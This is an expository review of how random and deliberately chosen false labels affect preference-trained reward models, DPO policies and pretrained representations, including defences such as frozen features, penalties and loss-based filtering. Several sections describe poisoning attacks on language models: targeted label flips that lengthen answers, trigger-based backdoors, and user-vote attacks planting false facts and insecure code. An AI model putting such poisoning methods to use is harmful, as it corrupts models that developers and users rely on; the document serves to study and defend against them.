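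The new method had higher accuracy than the baseline in most tests with flipped labels, but it wasn't consistently less sensitive to them. With the first Gemma and 40,000 comparisons, its accuracy on RewardBench fell by 4.9 points, from 72.5% to 67.6%, while the baseline's fell by 3.4. With the second Gemma, the new method's accuracy rose by 0.9 points while the baseline's fell by 8.2. Chance may account for some of these changes. Another method, GRM-SFT, gained two points on Unified-Feedback after the researchers reversed a quarter of its 400,000 labels. The researchers also trained 8-billion-parameter Llama policies, but without flipping any labels, so those results don't show how flipped labels affect a larger policy.

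*Beyond Binary Preferences* tested reward models trained with random labels instead of flipped ones. Accuracy on RewardBench was 80.4% with a quarter of the labels randomized, 75.7% with half, 72.2% with three quarters and 53.2% with all of them. The model trained entirely on random labels still got 66.8% of the reasoning questions right, compared with 61.9% for the model with half its labels randomized. A score on a single category can therefore be a misleading measure of how much a reward model has learned from its labels.

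### Why studies disagree about sensitivity

Lee and colleagues found that flipping 10% of the answers could spoil a robot's training. Duan and colleagues' baseline lost only a few points on most averages at 25% noise, and at 45% noise the policies Gao and colleagues trained still beat the original model. Much of this apparent disagreement arises because the researchers changed and measured different things.

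Noise rates don't always refer to the same thing. Randomizing 75% of the labels, for example, flips only about 37% of them.

The number of correct comparisons matters too. At a flip rate of 10%, the 2,000 answers in the B-Pref experiment may be only as informative as 1,280 correct ones, while 400,000 answers would be at least as informative as 256,000 correct ones. The number of passes over the data could also matter, because a flexible model that repeatedly sees the same flipped answers may eventually memorize them. Coste and colleagues used five passes and Duan and colleagues used two, but their experiments differ in too many other ways to isolate this effect.

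The same reward model can look robust or fragile depending on the measure. Accuracy on fixed pairs involves no search for answers the reward model overrates, while best-of-12,500 sampling involves a lot. A win rate above 50% against the original model shows that preference training was better than none, but the flips could still have done serious harm.

Errors in the test labels hide part of the damage too. Random flips in the test set pull a reward model's measured accuracy towards 50%, just as they pull a preference towards 50%. If 20% of the test labels are false, a fall in true accuracy from 90% to 80% is measured as a fall from 74% to 68%. Liu and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by having GPT-4 judge each pair in a widely used Anthropic dataset four times. They replaced labels that GPT-4 contradicted at least three times and dropped pairs on which it split evenly. This removes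 some false labels, but a reward model that shares GPT-4's biases will then look more accurate than it is.

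## How much more damage does deliberate falsification do than carelessness?

When Yang and colleagues flipped a random 30% of the labels in a large preference dataset, the trained policy moved only a little from the one that correct labels produce. When they chose which 30% to flip, it moved up to seven times as far on the same measure. Random flips partly cancel each other, whereas an attacker can choose flips that all push the policy in the same direction. An attacker who writes new comparisons, or who targets a subject that honest annotators never discuss, may need far less than 30% of the data.

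### What attackers control, know and want

An annotator who wants to sabotage a project usually controls only the labels on the questions they receive. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) calls this arguably the most realistic case. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) analyses a more powerful attacker, who supplies the data and so can also write the prompts and answers. An ordinary chatbot user has more control than an annotator but less than a data supplier. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) points out that users choose the prompt and can vote an answer up or down, but the model writes the answer.

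Attackers also differ in what they know. Nika and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the whole training setup and can find two answers whose features differ in any way the attack requires. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* assumes an attacker who can compute the features of every answer. A chatbot user normally sees only the prompt and the reply.

Some attackers only want to make the model worse. Others want to teach it a bias, such as writing longer answers, or to move it towards a complete policy chosen in advance. Still others want to plant a backdoor, so that the unwanted behaviour appears only when a prompt contains a trigger, which may be a word or a whole topic.

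Researchers have tried most of these combinations on language models. Rando and Tramèr planted backdoors that work on any prompt. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner and co-authors added new preference pairs. RankPoison, an attack by Wang and co-authors, only flips labels. Kusaka and colleagues report that Pathmanathan and co-authors have studied both flipped labels and added or replaced comparisons.

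### Why chosen flips add up

The difference between random and chosen flips is easiest to explain with a simplified policy called a log-linear policy. Every answer y to a prompt x has a fixed list of features ψ(x, y), and training adjusts only the weights θ. The probability of an answer is proportional to exp(θ · ψ). Let v be the features of the better answer minus those of the worse one, and let p be the probability that the DPO loss currently gives to the correct label.

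A correct label pulls the weights in the direction of v with strength β(1 − p). A flipped label pushes them in the opposite direction with strength βp. Replacing the correct label with the false one therefore removes the pull and adds the push, a total change of β(1 − p) + βp = β. In terms of the gradient,

gradient with the flip − gradient without it = βv

The shift does not depend on the probability p, so it is the same at every stage of training. For example, on the reward model that already favoured answer 1 by a lead of 1, the correct comparison had a force of 0.27 and the flipped one 0.73, which add up to 1.

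Two features of the bread answers, accuracy and length, are enough to show how these shifts combine. In all four comparisons below, the annotator correctly chose the more accurate answer, and β is 1.

| Comparison | Better answer minus worse answer (accuracy, length) | Change in the push on the weights if flipped |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.8, −0.6) |
| B | (0.8, −0.6) | (−0.8, +0.6) |
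| C | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.6, −0.8) |
| D | (0.6, −0.8) | (−0.6, +0.8) |

An attacker who wants longer answers flips B and D, where the better answer was shorter. The two pushes add up to (−1.4, +1.4). Flipping A and B instead gives (−1.6, 0), because their effects on length cancel. The average over all six ways of flipping two comparisons is (−1.4, 0). In this example, random flips weaken the preference for accuracy about as much on average as the attacker's flips do, but only the attacker's flips also teach a preference for length on average.

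The gap between the effects of deliberate and random flips grows with the number of flips. If half of the comparisons favour length by 1 and half disfavour it by 1, then 10,000 random flips typically leave a net push on length of about 100, while 10,000 flips chosen to favour length produce a push of 10,000.

The gradient depends on which labels are false, not on why they are false. If annotators sincerely prefer longer answers even when those answers are wrong, their mistakes concentrate on comparisons like B and D and add up just as deliberate ones would. Shared bias can therefore do as much harm as an attack on the same comparisons.

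Most chatbots aren't log-linear policies, because training also changes their features. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* gives a version of the identity for any differentiable policy. In this version, the shift depends on how sensitive the probabilities of the two answers are to changes in the model's parameters at their current values. The shift therefore changes during training, and an attacker can't calculate it exactly in advance. For a reward model with fixed features, the shift stays constant.

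### How many flips an attacker needs

Let θ† be the weights of the attacker's target policy, and let g† be the gradient of the total DPO loss on the honest data at θ†. Its length, ‖g†‖, measures how strongly the honest comparisons and any regularization push the policy away from the target. Training will settle at the target only if the flips cancel this gradient exactly.

In the standard setup, no feature list is longer than 1, so two of them can differ by at most 2 and a flip can shift the gradient by at most 2β. It follows that

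number of flips ≥ ‖g†‖ / (2β)

If the attacker only needs to get near the target, allowing a remaining gradient of up to δ lowers the minimum to (‖g†‖ − δ) / (2β).

To test the formula, suppose that 1,000 honest comparisons all favour accuracy, each with a feature difference of length 1, and that an attacker wants to undo the training completely. At the reference policy, p is one half, so each comparison contributes a gradient of length β/2. Without regularization, ‖g†‖ is 500β and the bound is 250 flips. The attacker actually needs 500 flips, enough to split the labels evenly, because each flip shifts the gradient by β, which is half the maximum shift used in the formula.

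The bound is therefore the minimum number of flips needed, which may not be enough. If the feature differences in the existing comparisons can't add up to the right direction, no set of flips will reach the target. Determining whether such a set exists is NP-hard in general, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently. The bound also applies to a single target, so a dataset that protects well against one bad policy may offer little protection against another that is equally harmful.

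A smaller β protects the policy only if g† stays the same. In the formula, a smaller β weakens each flip, but the effect of the honest comparisons is also proportional to β, so lowering β reduces that effect too.

Variety in the data gives clearer protection against flipped labels. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* also derives conditions under which no attack with a given number of flips can succeed. If the feature differences all point the same way, 100 flips can shift the gradient up to 100 times as far as the strongest single flip, compared with at most ten times as far if the differences are all at right angles to each other.

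The paper tests its attacks on comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a public dataset built from Reddit. In one test, the researchers chose seven of 50 comparisons to define the target, and their search found exactly those seven. Flipping them clearly changed the trained policy. This choice of target guaranteed that a successful set of flips existed, so the test gives little indication of how often a real attacker could reach their target.

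Kusaka and colleagues start with an attack that already works and ask how many of its flips are unnecessary. For example, if an attack flips two comparisons with exactly opposite feature differences, their effects cancel, so the attacker could leave both labels alone and get the same reward model. More generally, a reward model with fixed features responds only to the part of an attack that those features can represent, so many different sets of flips can have the same effect on it.

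This redundancy grows when there are many more comparisons than features. In simulations, Kusaka and colleagues could usually reduce the number of label changes an attack needed once there were more than about five times as many comparisons as features. They also prove that if one set of fixed features can represent everything another can, reaching the same target reward with the richer set takes at least as much change to the labels. Their theory assumes that an attacker can change the probability of each label continuously and that the reward model fits the resulting data perfectly. In practice, the attacker must round to whole labels, which can weaken the attack.

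### Why added comparisons must compete with honest ones

Adding a false comparison usually does less damage than flipping an honest one, because the honest comparison stays in the data. In the example with 1,000 comparisons that favour accuracy, an attacker could produce an even split with 500 flips, but would need 1,000 additions if the feature differences were the same size. However, an attacker who writes both answers can make their features as different as possible. If the differences are twice as large as in the honest comparisons, 500 additions are enough. With 2,000 honest comparisons, all these numbers double.

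Nika and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the number of comparisons an attacker must add to impose a target policy. According to the summary of their result in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, this number grows linearly with the size of the original dataset. It also depends on the distribution of the honest data and the distance between the target policy and the reference policy. Nika and colleagues conclude that when this distance is large, DPO tends to stay closer to the reference policy under attack than reinforcement learning with a separate reward model does.

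By contrast, Hillel and colleagues cite 2025 work by Souly and colleagues, which found that an attack's success depends on the number of malicious examples rather than their share of the data. The two results need not conflict. The linear bound concerns a whole policy, which the honest data strongly influence. A trigger phrase that appears in no honest comparison has its own direction in feature space, and the honest data don't affect what the model learns along that direction. Another million comparisons about bread would make it harder to reverse the model's learned preferences about bread, but they wouldn't necessarily counteract a few hundred comparisons about an invented word.

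### Random and chosen flips at the same budget

Yang and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between carelessness and attack. They trained a log-linear policy with 384 fixed features on 160,000 SHP comparisons and flipped 48,000 of them in three ways. They measured the effect as the average KL divergence between the policies trained on the original and altered labels, over 100 candidate answers to each of 5,000 new prompts.

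| Which 30% of labels they flipped | Divergence from the policy trained on the original labels |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.041 |
| Those whose two answers had the most different features | 0.155 |
| Those chosen to move the policy towards a target | 0.289 |

The random figure is an average over ten runs that differed by only about 0.001. The target for the third attack was a policy as far from the reference as the normally trained policy, but in the opposite direction.

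Part of the difference arises because some random flips had no effect. In 35,256 of the comparisons, or 22%, the two answers had identical features, so flipping the label changed nothing. About 22% of the random flips fell on these comparisons. The direction of the flips also mattered. Only 42% of the targeted flips fell among the 30% of comparisons with the largest potential effect, yet they changed the policy more than flipping that entire top 30% did.

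For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in a policy's weights, so the sevenfold gap in divergence corresponds to a change in weights about 2.7 times as large. The divergence also shows only that the policy is different, not how much worse its answers are. Yang and colleagues describe the 30% budget as a severe stress test rather than an estimate of how often attacks happen.

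They also tried smaller targeted attacks on 6,000 comparisons from each of three public datasets. These results aren't comparable with the ones above because each prompt had only two candidate answers.

| Labels flipped | SHP | Anthropic's HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | Remaining gradient at the target, relative to no flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.010 | 67–70% |
| 10% | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.024 | 48–52% |
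| 20% | 0.076 | 0.083 | 0.049 | 24–27% |
| 30% | 0.110 | 0.120 | 0.071 | 10–17% |

By flipping 5% of the labels, the attacker cancelled only about a third of the gradient that kept the policy away from its target. Reversing a policy's preferences in general therefore took a large budget in all three datasets. The sweep didn't include random flips, so how much more damage chosen flips do at 5% is unknown. Defenders can use the same gradient calculation to limit the influence of the most powerful comparisons.

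### Making answers longer with 5% of the labels

An attacker who wants to introduce one simple bias can achieve much more by flipping a small share of the labels. Kusaka and colleagues tested RankPoison, which aims to make a model's answers longer without changing much else. They flipped 5% of the labels in two public datasets and trained three language models with DPO, updating all of each model's parameters. They then removed the flips that were unnecessary according to their theory and trained again. The increases are relative to the same model trained on the original labels.

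| Dataset and model | Increase in length, 5% flipped | Labels flipped after the reduction | Increase in length after the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 44% | 4.3% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7B | 29% | 4.5% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13B | 25% | 4.6% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 55% | 3.5% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7B | 108% | 3.5% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13B | 163% | 4.0% | 127% |

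As the theory predicts, the savings are larger for HH-RLHF (about 161,000 comparisons) than for PKU-SafeRLHF (about 74,000), and within each dataset they shrink as the models' feature lists get longer. There were no savings on a third dataset, which had fewer training comparisons than features. A larger model wasn't consistently safer. The 13-billion-parameter Llama lengthened its answers more than the 7-billion-parameter one on HH-RLHF, but slightly less on PKU-SafeRLHF.

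These percentages probably exaggerate the change that a typical user would notice. The researchers calculated the percentage increase for each prompt and then averaged them, so a reply that grew from ten words to a hundred counts as a 900% increase and can outweigh many smaller changes. The standard errors are also large for the two Llama models on HH-RLHF, at 36 and 55 percentage points with 5% of labels flipped. Because nobody trained these models with 5% of labels flipped at random, the experiment doesn't show how much of the lengthening came from choosing which labels to flip, but there is no obvious reason why random flips would favour longer answers.

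### Behaviour tied to a trigger

Backdoors in preference data have had mixed success. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) adapts the training procedure of PoisonBench, a 2025 benchmark of how vulnerable language models are to poisoned preferences. The poisoned comparisons made up 10% of the data and favoured responses that expressed negative opinions about AI when the prompt was about AI, even if it didn't ask for an opinion. After one pass of DPO over the data, the attack succeeded on 30% of test prompts for a Pythia model and 7% for a Qwen model.

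The researchers also checked whether the models had learned the preference, by comparing the probabilities the models gave to the poisoned answers and to the answers paired with them. They concluded that the models had learned it but applied it only partly when writing new answers. This can happen because DPO compares only two answers at a time. A model may give a hostile answer a higher probability than the neutral answer paired with it in the training data and still write neither, because many other answers are possible.

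The result shows that a false preference in the data doesn't automatically become a behaviour, even when the attacker controls a tenth of the comparisons. Accuracy on poisoned pairs is therefore a poor substitute for reading what the model writes. An attack that succeeds on 7% of triggered prompts could still matter if the behaviour were dangerous.

### Poisoning through user ratings

Hillel and colleagues tested whether a large number of users dilutes one person's malicious votes, as companies that train on user feedback often assume. Their attacker has no special access, and prompts the model so that it sometimes gives a false answer, then upvotes that answer when it appears. The false answer should appear only sometimes because the attacker can't upvote an answer the model never gives, and training would have little left to reinforce if the model always gave it.

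Most of the experiments trained the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr-7B-beta with Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from approvals and disapprovals of single responses instead of comparisons between pairs. The researchers tried to teach the model about an imaginary animal called a wag, plant fake financial news in it and make it write insecure code. They mixed the false feedback with ordinary examples from UltraFeedback.

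To find the most that preference training could achieve, the researchers first put the false examples directly into the training data, which a normal user couldn't do. After training on 2,000 examples, 10% of them false, the model chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave false information in response to 93% of open questions. It scored 62.9% on a short test of general knowledge, compared with 63.2% before training, so a routine check of its abilities would have shown almost no change.

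Hillel and colleagues report that a user can also plant false facts, false financial news and insecure coding habits in a model just by submitting prompts and voting on responses. They found that the attack works with DPO as well as KTO, and that a few hundred interactions were enough. This contradicts the idea that preference training affects only a model's tone and style.

The conditions favoured the attacker, because the 200 false examples were a tenth of all the feedback. In a service with a million ratings, the same 200 would be 0.02% of the data. As with the sourdough comparisons, though, their share of the feedback on the same subject matters more, and they would be all of the feedback on wags.

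### How realistic is the assumed access?

The targeted flips in the experiment by Yang and colleagues required an attacker who could read all 160,000 comparisons, calculate their features and change any label. An employee with database access or an intruder might manage this. An annotator who labels 2% of the data can choose only among 3,200 comparisons, and someone like Dev, who misreports only where he has something to gain, will change fewer still.

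Collecting several votes per question limits an attacker further. If three people answer each question and the majority decides, a single attacker can change the result only where the other two disagree. At the 73% agreement typical of preference data, that's about 27% of the attacker's questions, and many of those will be close calls. This protection disappears if the attacker runs several accounts or the project collects only one vote per question.

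Exact knowledge of the features may matter less than the theory suggests. Kusaka and colleagues used each model's features from before preference training to calculate which flips to remove. Training then changed the whole model, but the attacks still lengthened answers with those flips removed. Developers often start from openly available models, so an attacker could plausibly obtain a good approximation of the features.

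Someone who publishes a dataset doesn't need this ingenuity, because they can write the prompts, answers and labels themselves. Anyone who downloads the data without checking it gives the publisher the access that Nika and colleagues assume. For a developer who trains on public preference data, where the comparisons come from may therefore matter more than whether individual annotators are honest.

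## When does a pretrained representation limit the damage?

Developers usually build a similarity model or a reward model from a network already trained on millions of images or a large body of text. The features that network has learned, called its pretrained representation, can limit the effect of false answers in three ways. Developers can freeze the features and train only a small layer on top, so false answers affect fewer parameters. They can let the features change but penalize or restrict how far they move, which keeps the model close to its starting point. They can also use the pretrained model's predictions to identify implausible answers. All three methods help most against random errors and least against false answers that consistently favour something the model already represents strongly.

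### What frozen features filter out

Suppose annotators make 100 comparisons between written answers, and a frozen language model gives each answer 20 features. For each comparison, let x be the first answer's features minus the second's, and let y be +1 if the annotator preferred the first answer and −1 otherwise. Ridge regression looks for the weights w that minimize

sum of (y − w · x)² + b|w|²

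where b is a penalty on large weights. One can recombine the 20 features into 20 uncorrelated directions, each with a squared singular value s², which is the sum of the squared differences along that direction over all 100 comparisons. If the two answers always differ in accuracy by 1, the accuracy direction has s² = 100. If they differ by only 0.1 in their use of commas, that direction has s² = 1. Ridge regression keeps a pattern in the labels along a given direction in the proportion

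s² / (s² + b)

With b = 10, it keeps 91% of a pattern along the accuracy direction and 9% of one along the comma direction.

Suppose the correct label always favours the more accurate answer, and 20 of the 100 labels flip at random. The labels' correlation with accuracy falls from 1 to 0.6, and ridge regression learns a weight of 0.55. The rest of the error has no pattern, so it spreads roughly evenly over the 99 other directions in which 100 labels can vary. The frozen features cover only 19 of those, so the model can't fit about four fifths of this error. If all 19 are as weak as comma use, the model keeps 9% of what remains, which shifts a typical prediction by about 0.03. A network flexible enough to use all 100 directions, with no penalty, could reproduce every flip.

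A pretrained representation doesn't filter out label errors that consistently favor one of its strong directions. Suppose fluency, like accuracy, has s² = 100, and the more accurate answer is less fluent in half of the comparisons. An attacker flips 20 labels from that half. The model again learns a weight of 0.55 for accuracy, but it also learns 0.36 for fluency, compared with about 0.07, positive or negative, after random flips. With 26 such targeted flips, fluency outweighs accuracy, and the model ranks fluent wrong answers above less fluent accurate ones. Raising the penalty doesn't help, because it shrinks both weights by the same factor.

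The formula may also explain why a rare trigger can work in a large dataset. If an invented word separates the two answers by 1 in only two comparisons, its direction has s² = 2, and the model keeps 17% of any pattern attached to it. With 200 such comparisons, the model keeps 95%, however many other comparisons the dataset contains. This assumes b stays fixed. If developers raise b in proportion to dataset size, the percentage kept depends on the trigger's share of the data rather than the number of comparisons it separates.

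### Features learned without labels

Most research on this subject concerns class labels, such as "cat" or "truck", rather than comparisons. In *Investigating Why Contrastive Learning Benefits Robustness against Label Noise*, Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022) used ridge regression to analyse contrastive learning, a popular kind of pretraining. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar features to two altered versions of the same picture, such as a crop and a blurred copy, and different features to different pictures. This pretraining uses no labels, so false labels can't affect it.

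Xue and colleagues assume that the data contain sub-classes, such as apples and oranges within the class "fruit", and that altered pictures from the same sub-class resemble one another far more than pictures from different ones. They prove that the features then have one large singular value per sub-class and much smaller ones otherwise, and that the correct labels lie mostly along the large ones. A linear layer on such features has to give nearly the same output for every picture in a sub-class, so in effect the labels in each sub-class vote. In the ideal case, with sub-classes of equal size, the layer recovers every correct label as long as the share of false labels is below

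1 / (1 + c)

where c is the largest share of a sub-class's false labels that name the same wrong class. With ten classes and errors spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, c is 1/9 and the limit is 90%. If all the false labels in a sub-class name the same wrong class, c is 1 and the limit is 50%. When the largest sub-class is twice the size of the smallest, the two limits fall to 82% and 33%.

A comparison between two options has only one wrong answer, so c is always 1 and the limit can't exceed 50%. The extreme noise rates in this research are therefore less impressive than they sound. When 80% of the labels in a ten-class dataset are false at random, the correct class still gets 20% of the labels and each wrong class gets about 9%. If we count only the labels for the correct class and one wrong class, 69% are right, which corresponds to a flip rate of 31% in a comparison.

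Xue and colleagues tested the benefit of contrastive pretraining on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, by fine-tuning whole networks with several noise-resistant methods, including Mixup and ELR. With 80% false labels, pretraining raised Mixup's accuracy from 40.7% to 74.8% and ELR's from 69.5% to 77.7%. With 20% false labels, both gained only about one percentage point. Pretraining mainly shrank the weak directions, which delayed the memorization of false labels but didn't prevent it. It barely changed how well the strong directions matched the correct labels.

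### A frozen network can still overfit

A classifier trained on frozen features can still have many parameters. EfficientNet-B0, a small vision network, gives each image 1,280 features, so a linear classifier for ten classes has 12,810 parameters. In *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, Wang and Zhang (2026) trained this classifier on only 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With correct labels, it reached 88.8% accuracy. When they made 40% of the training labels false, accuracy fell to 49.0%, even though only the classifier was trained on those labels.

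Wang and Zhang then kept only the directions in which the features varied most. With about 60 of them, accuracy recovered to 85.0%. The first 40 directions held 98.7% of the measured difference between the classes, so the other 1,240 added little useful information but made it much easier for the classifier to fit false labels. Discarding directions at random also helped, but less.

Tuning the penalty improved accuracy even more than discarding directions. In a second experiment, the researchers set aside 1,000 correctly labelled images to choose the settings. At 40% noise, accuracy was 50.2% with the default penalty, 84.1% with the best number of directions and 85.9% with all the directions and a tuned penalty. The tuned penalty was also best for the other two networks and at 20% noise. Anyone training a reward model on frozen features could tune the penalty the same way, but would need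 a set of trusted comparisons.

Wang and Zhang acknowledge that these results have a narrow basis. All the errors were random, and the training sets were small. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, keeping all the directions was still best at 20% noise.

### Freezing against fine-tuning

Fine-tuning the whole network can give higher accuracy than freezing the pretrained features, even though it lets false labels change more parameters. *Contrastive Representations for Label Noise Require Fine-Tuning* (Nodet, Lemaire and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches from the same contrastive features, using six methods designed for false labels. Fine-tuning was more accurate with all six methods at every random noise rate up to 80%. On CIFAR-100 at 80% noise, accuracy ranged from 50.4% to 73.2% with fine-tuning and from 41.6% to 63.7% with frozen features. At 95% noise, freezing was more accurate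 with three of the six methods.

Fine-tuning was also ahead when every label was correct, by 3 to 12 percentage points, so its lead doesn't mean that it resists false labels better. Nodet and colleagues suggest that their single linear layer was too simple for the task. The drop in accuracy when 80% of the labels became false is a fairer test of resistance, and fine-tuning's drop was smaller than freezing's with three of the methods and larger with the other three.

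*Fine-tuning Pre-trained Models for Robustness Under Noisy Labels* (Ahn, Ko and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches on several pretrained vision models, also using CIFAR-100. The figures below give the best accuracy at any point in training, using an ordinary loss with no special treatment of false labels.

| Pretrained model | 60% false, frozen | 60% false, fine-tuned | 90% false, frozen | 90% false, fine-tuned |
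|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 81.0% | 88.6% | 64.6% | 63.4% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 70.3% | 79.4% | 52.5% | 54.2% |
| CLIP | 74.0% | 80.2% | 51.2% | 27.5% |
| MSN | 59.2% | 67.1% | 22.3% | 5.9% |
| MAE | 48.1% | 60.3% | 19.9% | 8.0% |

At 60% noise, all five models did better with fine-tuning. At 90%, fine-tuning badly damaged three of them and made little difference to the other two. Ahn and colleagues plotted the features before and after fine-tuning. With 10% false labels, the features of pictures in the same class moved closer together, but with 90% the classes became mixed up.

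The frozen versions also lost accuracy during training. At 90% noise, the frozen ViT-B/16 peaked at 64.6% accuracy but ended training at 39.5%. Stopping at the right moment would have avoided most of that loss, but finding that moment also requires trusted labels.

The noise rate at which freezing becomes the better choice can't be applied to comparisons, because the false labels in these tests were spread over 99 wrong classes. The results do suggest that whether to freeze depends on how much the features need to improve for the task and how much correct information the labels still contain.

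### Using the pretrained model's own predictions

Ahn and colleagues combined the two approaches in a method called TURN. It first trains a linear layer on frozen features, using a loss that limits the influence of false labels. Within each class, it then fits two bell curves to the losses of the training examples and keeps the examples that probably belong to the low-loss group. It fine-tunes the whole network on those examples, then repeats the selection and fine-tuning several times.

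At 90% noise, TURN raised the accuracy of ViT-B/16 to 84.5%, about 20 percentage points above freezing or fine-tuning alone. With MAE, accuracy reached only 28.5%. MAE's initial features separated the classes poorly, so they were less useful for detecting false labels.

A pretrained language model can similarly help identify mistaken comparisons. After pretraining on many texts about baking, it will probably assign a higher probability to the claim that yeast makes dough rise than to the claim that warmth alone does. If an annotator mistakenly favours the second claim, the comparison should have an unusually high loss. The ordinary preference loss responds most strongly to such comparisons, so the training method has to discard them or reduce their weight.

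This protection is biased against honest answers that are correct but surprising, and against the preferences of people whose views are rare in the pretraining data. It also misses false answers that repeat a popular misconception, because the pretrained model may have learned the same misconception.

Errors in the pretraining data can change the features too. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) pretrained networks on images after giving up to 30% of them a wrong class label or another image's description. They then froze each network and trained linear classifiers on its features for new tasks. Error rates of 5% or 10% slightly improved average accuracy on 14 tasks whose training and test images came from the same source. But even a 5% error rate lowered accuracy when the sources differed, for example when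 a classifier trained on photographs had to recognize sketches.

Chen and colleagues found that the pretraining errors flattened the spectrum of the features, so the strongest direction accounted for less of the total and the weaker ones for more. The ridge formula implies that these features would also filter out later false answers less well, because the penalty works by treating strong and weak directions differently.

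### What changes when the labels are comparisons

The ridge formula applies directly to a reward model that adds up frozen features, except that the formula assumes a squared loss instead of a logistic one. But a comparison depends only on the difference between two options, and subtracting their features can cancel the strongest directions. Two answers to "Why does bread dough rise?" are both about bread, so the topic, probably one of the strongest features of each answer, cancels almost completely. The remaining difference may lie mostly along weaker directions such as accuracy or tone.

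A strong penalty would suppress correct preferences along with false ones if the correct preferences depend on weak directions in the representation. Class labels avoid this problem because the classes in common test collections differ along strong directions, as the 98.7% figure for CIFAR-10 shows. Human preferences may not be as concentrated in strong directions.

A representation that limits the damage from false similarity judgements can also stop a model from learning from correct ones. The representations that Xue and colleagues analyse resist false labels because they give all pictures in a sub-class nearly the same features. If all tabby cats had identical features, neither false nor correct answers could teach the model that one tabby looks more like a second than a third.

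### Keeping the structure of a similarity space

Developers can penalize changes to a model's pretrained features instead of freezing them. In ridge regression, this means replacing |w|² with |w − w₀|², where w₀ holds the pretrained weights. With a penalty strength of b = 10, the learned weight along a direction with s² = 1 is 9% the data's estimate and 91% the pretrained value. Along a direction with s² = 100, the proportions are reversed. Consistently false answers can therefore still change the weights along a strong direction, but weak patterns in the answers no longer erase what the model learned in pretraining.

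A low-rank update, like the small added matrices that Fu and colleagues trained in DreamSim, restricts the number of directions in which a layer can change, but not how far it can move along them. A single direction is enough for an attacker with one aim. For example, if a layer's output has a feature that measures accuracy, a rank-one change can reverse that feature's sign and leave every other feature unchanged.

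Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, showed how much a penalty towards the start can matter even when people answer sincerely. They froze several vision models and used the THINGS odd-one-out answers to learn a matrix W that transforms the features. For the larger CLIP model, W has 768 rows and 768 columns, or about 590,000 entries. The researchers compared three ways of restraining it:

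- The "naive" transform penalizes large entries in W, so it shrinks any feature that doesn't help to predict the answers.
- The "global" transform penalizes the distance between W and a multiple of the identity matrix, which would leave the relative positions of all the images unchanged.
- The "gLocal" transform adds a second penalty for changing which images are close neighbours, calculated on the ImageNet collection.

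The naive transform kept the same nearest neighbour for only 12.2% of ImageNet test images, while the global transform did so for 73.7% and gLocal for 76.3%. These differences affected performance on other tasks, as the table shows for CLIP. "Five-example accuracy" is the average accuracy of classifiers trained on five examples per class.

| Features | Agreement with THINGS answers | Five-example accuracy |
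|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.7% | 67.7% |
| Naive transform | 60.1% | 47.6% |
| gLocal transform | 60.1% | 69.9% |

Both transforms agreed with people equally well, and much better than the original features did, but the naive transform lost 20 percentage points of accuracy while gLocal gained about two. The THINGS questions mostly contrast broad categories, such as animals and tools, so training on them does little to preserve the difference between two breeds of dog. False answers could also damage parts of the representation that few correct answers constrain, and a penalty for moving away from the pretrained representation should limit that damage.

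AligNet, the later method from Muttenthaler and colleagues, puts a teacher model between the human answers and the final model. A statistical model first combines the THINGS answers into a probability for each possible choice. The researchers then create the teacher by fitting a transformation of a large vision model's features to those probabilities, rather than to each person's choice, with a penalty like the global transform's. The teacher labels new triplets of ImageNet images, two from one cluster and one from another, and a student model learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. A further penalty keeps the student's parameters close to their pretrained values.

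This design should make isolated mistakes nearly harmless. If one annotator makes a mistake about a cat and a hammer, the answers about other animals and tools will outweigh it before the student is trained. Errors that remain in the teacher are more dangerous because they are repeated across however many new triplets the researchers generate, with no honest annotators' answers to offset them. Both points are inferred from the design, not from a test with false answers.

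Penalties and teachers also don't show whether the questions suit the model's purpose. Sundaram and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained vision models on several collections of sincere similarity judgements. Training on NIGHTS, whose images differ in details such as layout and pose, improved performance on tasks such as counting objects, while training on THINGS reduced performance on some tasks. This is probably because someone comparing broad categories can ignore how many dogs are in a picture. Training on such answers can teach a model to ignore the number too, even if every answer is correct.

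### Random answers and inverted answers

Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues also trained the gLocal transform on data in which they had replaced every human choice with a different object. In some cases the model's features didn't change, and in others they changed in a way that made the model perform substantially worse on other tasks.

The penalty may explain why some cases showed no change. It does not increase when W shrinks all the features by the same factor, which makes the three similarities in every triplet nearly equal but leaves each image's neighbours the same. This is a good solution when no arrangement of the images can satisfy the answers. Random answers should have a similar effect, though the model might fit some chance patterns in them.

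Inverted preferences are more dangerous because they are as consistent as correct ones. If every label in the bread example favours the less accurate answer, ridge regression learns a weight of −0.91 for accuracy instead of +0.91. Only an outside reference, such as the pretrained model's predictions or a few trusted comparisons, could reveal the reversal.

| Training answers | Effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
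| Preferences, all random | The reward model does little better than guessing | Tested, with 53.2% accuracy on RewardBench |
| Preferences, all inverted | The reward model learns the opposite ranking | Inferred from the ridge formula |
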